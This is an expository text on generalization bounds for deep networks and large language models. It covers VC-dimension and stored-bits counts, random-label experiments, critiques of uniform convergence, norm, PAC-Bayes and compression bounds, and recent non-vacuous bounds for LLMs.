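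Language models have far more data for their size. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Even for a single layer, the bound would require about 36 tokens per parameter, since log₂ of 70 billion is about 36. Meta has also published the depth of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. It has 405 billion parameters in 126 blocks and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 38.5 per parameter, while L log₂ W is about 4,860. The comparison makes the bound look better than it should, because the model uses softmax attention, for which the known bounds are much worse.

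Treating every token as an example also violates the theorem's requirement that examples be independent, because each token depends on the ones before it. The natural independent unit is a whole document. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Counted in documents, language models have more parameters than examples, as the image network does.

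### Counting the stored bits

If a computer stores each parameter in b bits, the network can compute at most 2^(bW) functions, so its VC dimension is at most bW. This cruder count applies to every architecture, including softmax transformers with layer normalisation.

For a network with W = 10⁹ parameters, L = 32 layers and b = 16 bits per parameter, the stored-bits bound is 1.6 × 10¹⁰, about 60 times smaller than WL log₂ W, which is about 10¹². The stored-bits bound is also smaller for the image network, where 32-bit parameters give 55 million, compared with 116 million from the layer-by-layer bound. At that network's width, the layer-by-layer bound would be smaller only if the effective depth were below about 1.7.

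Bounds that assume exact real weights cover a larger class of networks than any computer can represent. The upper bounds still hold at any precision. The matching lower bounds do not hold at lower precision, because they rely on bit extraction, which would need about 50 binary digits per weight for a network with a billion parameters and 32 layers.

The finite count also gives an error bound directly. With N = 2^(bW) functions, the estimate 2Ne^(−2mε²) from the start of the theory limits the gap to about √(bW ln 2/(2m)). For Llama 3.1 in 16-bit numbers, this is about 0.38 if we again pretend that the tokens are independent and the question is yes or no. This bound is weak but not vacuous, and the most successful recent bounds for language models improve on this calculation. For the image network, the same formula gives about 20, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

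### Networks that fit random labels

These bounds could be loose, and a network's true growth function could be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the training labels with random ones and training the same architectures again with the same settings. The images then carry no information about their labels, so no method can do better than guessing on new images. The table gives their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping. The last row is for ImageNet, with 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes.

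| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3 on ImageNet | not given | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

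Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, faster than they fitted random labels. Weight decay did not prevent the Inception network or the fully connected ones from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge. Test error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

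For yes/no labels, the chance that a network can produce a random labelling of m given examples is the number of labellings it can produce on them divided by 2^m. If it could produce fewer than 1 per cent of all labellings, it would fit a random one less than 1 per cent of the time. The same reasoning works for ten classes, and the fully connected network with three hidden layers fitted all 50,000 random labels, so the number of labellings it can produce is probably a sizeable share of the maximum. Even a share of one in a thousand would leave the yes/no error bound at 1.18, so computing the growth function exactly would not make the guarantee useful.

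*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class. If training did, the gap between training and test error would be small. Random labels force the test error up, so the training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point to a gap in this reasoning. The reasoning covers every network that training can reach on some data, however unlikely. A better bound could consider only the networks that training reaches on typical data with their true labels.

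### When a bound must hold for a whole class

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested the strongest version of that proposal by keeping only the classifiers that the training algorithm outputs on typical samples. A uniform convergence bound limits, with high probability over the sample, the gap between training error and true error for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which the best possible two-sided bound of this kind is almost 1, even for the restricted class.

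In one such problem, each input has a short signal part that determines its label and a noise part with D random coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, m. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step per example, so its weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). On a new input, the signal shifts the classifier's output by 4 toward the correct label, and the noise shifts it by a random amount with standard deviation 32√(m/D). With m = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, that standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier is wrong on about 4 new inputs in 100,000.

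For a training input, the noise adds about 32 in the correct direction, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise. If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input, the contribution becomes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all m inputs wrong. The noise is symmetric around zero, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform bound may ignore a small fraction δ of samples, but it must ignore the same samples for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples, the bound must cover both the sample and its reversal. It must therefore hold for a classifier whose true error is nearly 0 and a sample on which that classifier's error is 1.

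They found the same effect in a trained network with 100,000 ReLU units and inputs on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result drew several replies. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, object that its bad case is a good classifier that performs badly on some sample, while a guarantee only needs to rule out bad classifiers that perform well on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter limit their theorem to two-sided bounds, but argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, are in effect two-sided.

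Zhou and colleagues study linear regression in which a few coordinates matter and many tiny "junk" coordinates let the predictor fit the noise in the labels exactly. Suppose the label is pure noise y of variance σ². The fitted predictor gives y on the training inputs and −y on their reversals, so its average squared error on the reversed sample is 4σ², while its true error is about σ². Every two-sided bound is therefore off by at least 3σ². However, a uniform bound over predictors with both zero training error and a small norm does show that the minimum-norm predictor approaches the best possible error, though neither condition is enough by itself. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the approach and recovers known results on when such predictors succeed.

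*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) uses uniform convergence to bound the gap between training error and true error for a surrogate, a predictor close to the trained one. In the regression problem, the surrogate is what the same algorithm would produce if the labels had no noise. Separate arguments bound how much the two predictors differ in training error and in true error.

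These replies show that uniform convergence can still work as a method of proof when we know a good deal about the distribution. Bartlett and Long show that this knowledge is needed. In one regression problem, the inputs come from a finite list, each with a noisy label. The minimum-norm predictor reproduces the noise on points that appear once in the training data, so it does badly on a constant share of the list. In a second problem, there are infinitely many possible inputs, and the minimum-norm predictor does well because new inputs rarely match a training point. After merging repeated points, the training data and the resulting predictors can look the same in both problems.

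A valid bound computed only from the trained predictor, the sample size and δ must be large for the finite list, so it is large for the other problem too. On that problem, the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time for most sample sizes n, even though the excess error is at most of order 1/√n. The only extra condition is that the bound must not worsen too quickly as data are added.

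### Weight norms and margins

The most common alternative to counting parameters is to measure them. Suppose a network classifies nearly all its training examples by a margin γ, which is how far the score of the correct class exceeds the next best. Nagarajan and Kolter summarise two widely cited bounds, up to logarithms, as

(B·L·√h / (γ√m)) × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (distance from initialisation).

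Here B is the length of the longest input, h is the width, and the spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. The distance is relative to the layers' norms. Such a bound needs large margins and small weights. Small weights are the harder of the two to arrange in a deep network, because the layers' spectral norms multiply. Five layers that each stretch by a factor of 2 contribute 32 to the product, and five that stretch by 4 contribute 1,024.

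Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one example at a time until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With m training examples, test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the weight norms increased with m, and the bounds based on them grew at least like m^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of almost 5. The bounds behaved better with larger batches. Bounds based on the VC dimension always fall like 1/√m for a fixed architecture.

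A smaller norm doesn't reliably indicate a better model either. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm kernel method and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2 per cent. When they first applied a wavelet transform to the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6 per cent.

### Short descriptions and noisy weights

The stored-bits count charges every function the same price of bW bits. A compression bound charges each function the length of its own description. We fix a code before seeing the data, in which no codeword begins another, and give a function with a codeword of ℓ bits a share 2^(−ℓ) of the permitted failure probability δ. The shares add up to at most δ, because the codewords of such a code satisfy that inequality. For a loss between 0 and Δ, the expected loss then exceeds the training loss by at most

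Δ√((ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

A trained network gets a useful bound if its description is short compared with the data. Its parameter count matters only insofar as it affects the length of that description. But the bound holds for the model described, which is usually a compressed version of the one people use.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to probability distributions over networks. We choose a prior distribution over parameters before seeing the data and a posterior distribution after training. The relative entropy between the two, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, replaces the penalty ℓ ln 2. The guarantee covers the average error of networks drawn from the posterior.

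Suppose the prior is centred on the initial weights and the posterior on the trained ones, both add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 to every weight, and training moved the weights a total distance of 10. The relative entropy is 10²/(2 × 0.1²) = 5,000, regardless of the number of weights W. On 50,000 examples, the gap is then about 0.22. But the network has to keep its low training error when we disturb every weight by about 0.1, and the same noise raises the error more when there are more weights.

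*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) surveys earlier work, starting with Dziugaite and Roy, who in 2017 optimised a posterior directly and got a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network on MNIST. Later work extended such bounds to convolutional networks with up to 20 layers. Most of these bounds apply to networks with random weights or to compressed networks, and may not hold for the original network.

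One can also keep the model fixed and apply the bound to the choice of prompt. There are 50,000⁵⁰ possible prompts of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the natural log of that number is about 541. A uniform prior over these prompts therefore bounds the generalization gap by about 0.52 on 1,000 examples and by 1.6 on 100, which is vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to get useful bounds from small datasets.

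### The best bounds for language models

The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a bound above that is vacuous.

The first non-vacuous bounds for language models treated documents as the examples and required such severe compression that the models wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, without assuming that they are independent. Given the text so far, the difference between the loss on the next token and its expected value averages zero. The running sums of these differences form a martingale, so Azuma's inequality limits how far they stray from zero. With 2 to 4 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens,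 the method gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

The tokens are still dependent, though. The bound covers only the contexts that occur in the training text, with the next token drawn afresh.

Finzi and colleagues tightened the inequality. Let C be the number of bits in the model's description times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens, apart from a negligible term. In natural-logarithm units, their bound on the gap is C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) plus the loss caused by rounding the weights, where V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies. With 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and V = 50,000, they estimate a gap of about 1.8 on top of a training loss of about 2. They evaluated the bound on the open Pythia models with 4 bits per parameter, and it improved as the models grew. They excluded the largest model, with 12 billion parameters,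 because the rounding failed.

The tightest bounds for models with a billion parameters come from Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*. They describe a model by how to train it:

1. A "student" model, built from a known random seed, generates numbered candidate batches of text.
2. A "teacher" model, trained on real data, selects one by a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample of the teacher's own text.
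3. The code records only the number of that batch. The student trains on the batch, and the process repeats.

Anyone with the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training and get the same student. Each number takes about as many bits as the relative entropy between teacher and student, so the code is short when the two agree. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter, and less for larger models. Using 1 bit instead of 4 in the formula reduces the gap from 2.1 to about 0.7.

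In these experiments, larger models reached the same loss with shorter codes, even though the models' parameter counts differed by a factor of a hundred. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as one would expect if the model had begun to memorise the data.

The guarantee applies to the student. Finding the actual code would take time exponential in the relative entropy, so Qiu and colleagues compute only the code's length, which is enough for the theorem.

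*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the entries a model activates in a learned dictionary of features instead of the model's weights, but its bounds are looser. All losses in the table are in bits per token. The entries for Finzi and colleagues and for Qiu and colleagues are estimates that assume a training loss of 2 nats, and the others are published results.

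| Bound | Training loss | Bound on expected loss | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, 3 bits per parameter | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| Qiu and colleagues, 1 bit per parameter | 2.9 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| Sparse features, GPT-2 Small, 32,000 samples | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Sparse features, GPT-2 Small, 200,000 samples | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Sparse features, Gemma-2B, 32,000 samples | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
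| Sparse features, Gemma-2B, 200,000 samples | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

Even the best of these bounds allows a generalization gap much larger than the one people observe, which Finzi and colleagues describe as extremely small when models see each text only a few times.

### Where the classical count still applies

A bound from the VC dimension holds for every distribution and every learning rule, and we can compute it from the architecture before collecting any data. Bounds based on margins, norms or code lengths don't offer this, because those quantities have to be measured on the trained model and may give a weak bound. Yang and colleagues, who count parameters for transformers, defend the resulting bound as a baseline that norm-based bounds should have to beat.

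The failures of uniform convergence also do not contradict the classical theorem that, for classification, a class is learnable for every distribution only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can still fail to explain why one algorithm generalizes on one distribution.

The shortage of data does not matter for impossibility proofs, because we choose the inputs and can use far more of them than there are parameters. Such a proof has to rule out every setting of the parameters, so norm and compression bounds cannot replace counting sign patterns. A norm bound leaves open whether larger weights would succeed, and a compression bound covers only models with short descriptions.
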